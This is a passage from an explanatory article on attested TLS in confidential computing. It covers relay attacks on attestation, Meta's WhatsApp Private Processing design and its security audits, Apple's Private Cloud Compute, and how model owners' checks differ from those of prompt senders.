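They also compare the flaw's severity score of 7.5 with Fabricked's 5.9, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. That comparison is unreliable, since AMD's score for Fabricked is probably too low. But the relay attack does make stealing a single key more serious, because someone who extracts one short-lived key through a side channel could impersonate the whole server.

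The researchers' remedy is to finish the handshake first and then ask for a report that includes a value derived from the connection's secret. An attacker in the middle has two connections with different secrets, so the value won't match. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties a report to the current connection without changing the application. TLSLatch keeps the server's ordinary certificate as a separate check, which an IETF draft on requirements for attested connections also recommends.

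Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues for attesting before supplying secrets, an approach his company, Anjuna, sells. The key release above follows a similar order. The key service encrypts the weights key for the public key in the token, so an attacker who only relays messages can't decrypt it. If the service checked the token but then sent the weights key over the same connection without this encryption, the attacker would get the model.

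### How a phone checks a server before sending a prompt

A person with a private message can't run a key service, so an app has to make the decision. Meta's Private Processing does this for WhatsApp users who ask an AI model to summarise their messages. It runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100s. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company last updated in October 2026, describes the process:

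1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that it is a real WhatsApp client but not which one.
2. It sends a connection request through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which removes the phone's internet address. Meta's gateway then picks a server without knowing who is asking.
3. The server creates a new key pair. AMD's security processor signs a report that covers the server's software, the public key and the phone's nonce.
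4. The phone checks the signature against AMD's root key, which is built into the app, and rejects firmware below a minimum version. It also checks that the software appears in a public log and that Meta hasn't revoked it.
5. The phone encrypts the prompt for that server.

The server's virtual machine has already checked the GPU's report by this point, and it shuts down if that check fails.

Step 3 uses a nonce and a public key, which is one of the seven combinations that failed. But the server makes a new key pair for each request, so an attacker would seemingly have to steal a new key for every conversation.

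Hiding the user in step 2 protects against a different attack. If Meta could choose the server, someone inside the company could tamper with one machine and send a particular journalist's requests there. With random assignment, they would have to tamper with many machines. Suppose that one server in 1,000 is compromised. A single session then has a 0.1% chance of reaching it, but over 1,000 sessions the chance of reaching it at least once is

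1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The attacker still wouldn't know whose prompt it was unless the text identified the user. Some features send later traffic straight to the chosen server, which can reveal the user's address to Meta. For those features, Meta relies on random selection, limits on retries and a minimum number of servers to choose from.

### What a public log adds

A model's owner can approve the hash of one software release and wait before accepting the next. An app can't easily keep a list of approved hashes, because Meta releases a new base image every week. Instead, Meta sends the hash of each release to Cloudflare, which adds it to a log with a timestamp and signs it. The phone accepts only software with a valid signature from Cloudflare.

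Meta could still write a version that copies prompts, but it couldn't run that version without leaving a public record in the log, and researchers could then ask for the file. But Meta gives the files to "eligible researchers" and may hold some back for about 90 days while a security fix is confidential. It keeps the model and the system prompts private, so outsiders get only a hash of each. Meta also notes that the log is a simple list, without the Merkle tree that some transparency logs use to let outsiders detect a removed or altered entry. Users therefore have to trust Cloudflare to keep the log honestly.

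Researchers who get a file still need to know which source code it came from. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta has made progress toward reproducible images but hasn't fully achieved them.

### What the auditors found

Trail of Bits, a security company, examined the system before its launch and found 28 problems, eight of them of high severity. Several would have let an attacker get past attestation while the report still looked valid:

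- The server loaded some configuration after the measurement. An insider could have used it to make the server run extra code that recorded every message.
- The measurement left out tables in which the host describes the machine's hardware. A host could have invented devices and had the virtual machine give them access to its memory.
- The phone believed the firmware's own statement of its version instead of checking AMD's certificate, so old firmware with known flaws could pass as new.
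- The report contained nothing specific to a connection. An attacker who broke into one server once could have reused its report and keys indefinitely.

Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. It fixed the last one on this list by adding the phone's TLS nonce to each report. That stopped the reuse of old reports, but a nonce alone was the first method that failed against relay attacks. Trail of Bits had recommended a value derived from the whole handshake.

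The full audit, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), also found that a phone would accept any genuine AMD processor, wherever it was. An attacker who extracted a key from an AMD machine at home could have posed as Meta. Meta now publishes the identities of its approved processors in the log.

In a separate audit, NCC Group (2025) considered hardware attacks infeasible as long as the log includes those identities. This seems too generous, since Meta's own technicians can reach the listed machines. The audit also came out two months before TEE.fail. NCC Group was more careful about targeting, judging attacks on a chosen user infeasible if Meta doesn't collude with a company such as Fastly or Cloudflare.

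Apple relies more on inspecting the hardware. Its Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests from iPhones on servers with Apple's own chips. According to Apple's 2024 description, the company takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case and turning on a tamper switch. It checks the servers again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Each server then gets a certificate, and a phone won't send data to a server without one. Apple also logs its software publicly and hides users behind a relay. Inspection can catch the interposers that attestation can't detect, but customers have to trust Apple and the observer to report the results accurately.

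### Why an owner and a prompt sender want different checks

Meta owns the model and runs the servers, so its system protects users from Meta but doesn't have to protect the weights from the operator. A company that rents servers for its model has to protect both its users and its weights, and a check that satisfies the company may do little to protect its users.

| | Model owner | Prompt sender |
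|---|---|---|
| When to check | Before releasing the key, and again after a restart or update | On every new connection |
| Software | A build the owner has approved | A build that anyone can examine |
| Machine | A known chip in a known building | One that the operator couldn't choose for this user |
| Main worry about approved software | It sends out the weights | It records or keeps the prompt |

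The owner's approval of a build gives users little assurance about their prompts, because the owner may want to keep them. Publishing the server software lets users examine it, but it can also help an attacker look for bugs that expose the weights.

The owner and the user can also disagree about how many servers should run the model. An owner would like to restrict it to a few that someone has inspected, while a user is better hidden among many. A public list of approved chips, like the one Meta now logs, can serve both if it is long enough. The owner decides which chips go on the list, and the relay keeps the operator from choosing which of them a particular user gets.
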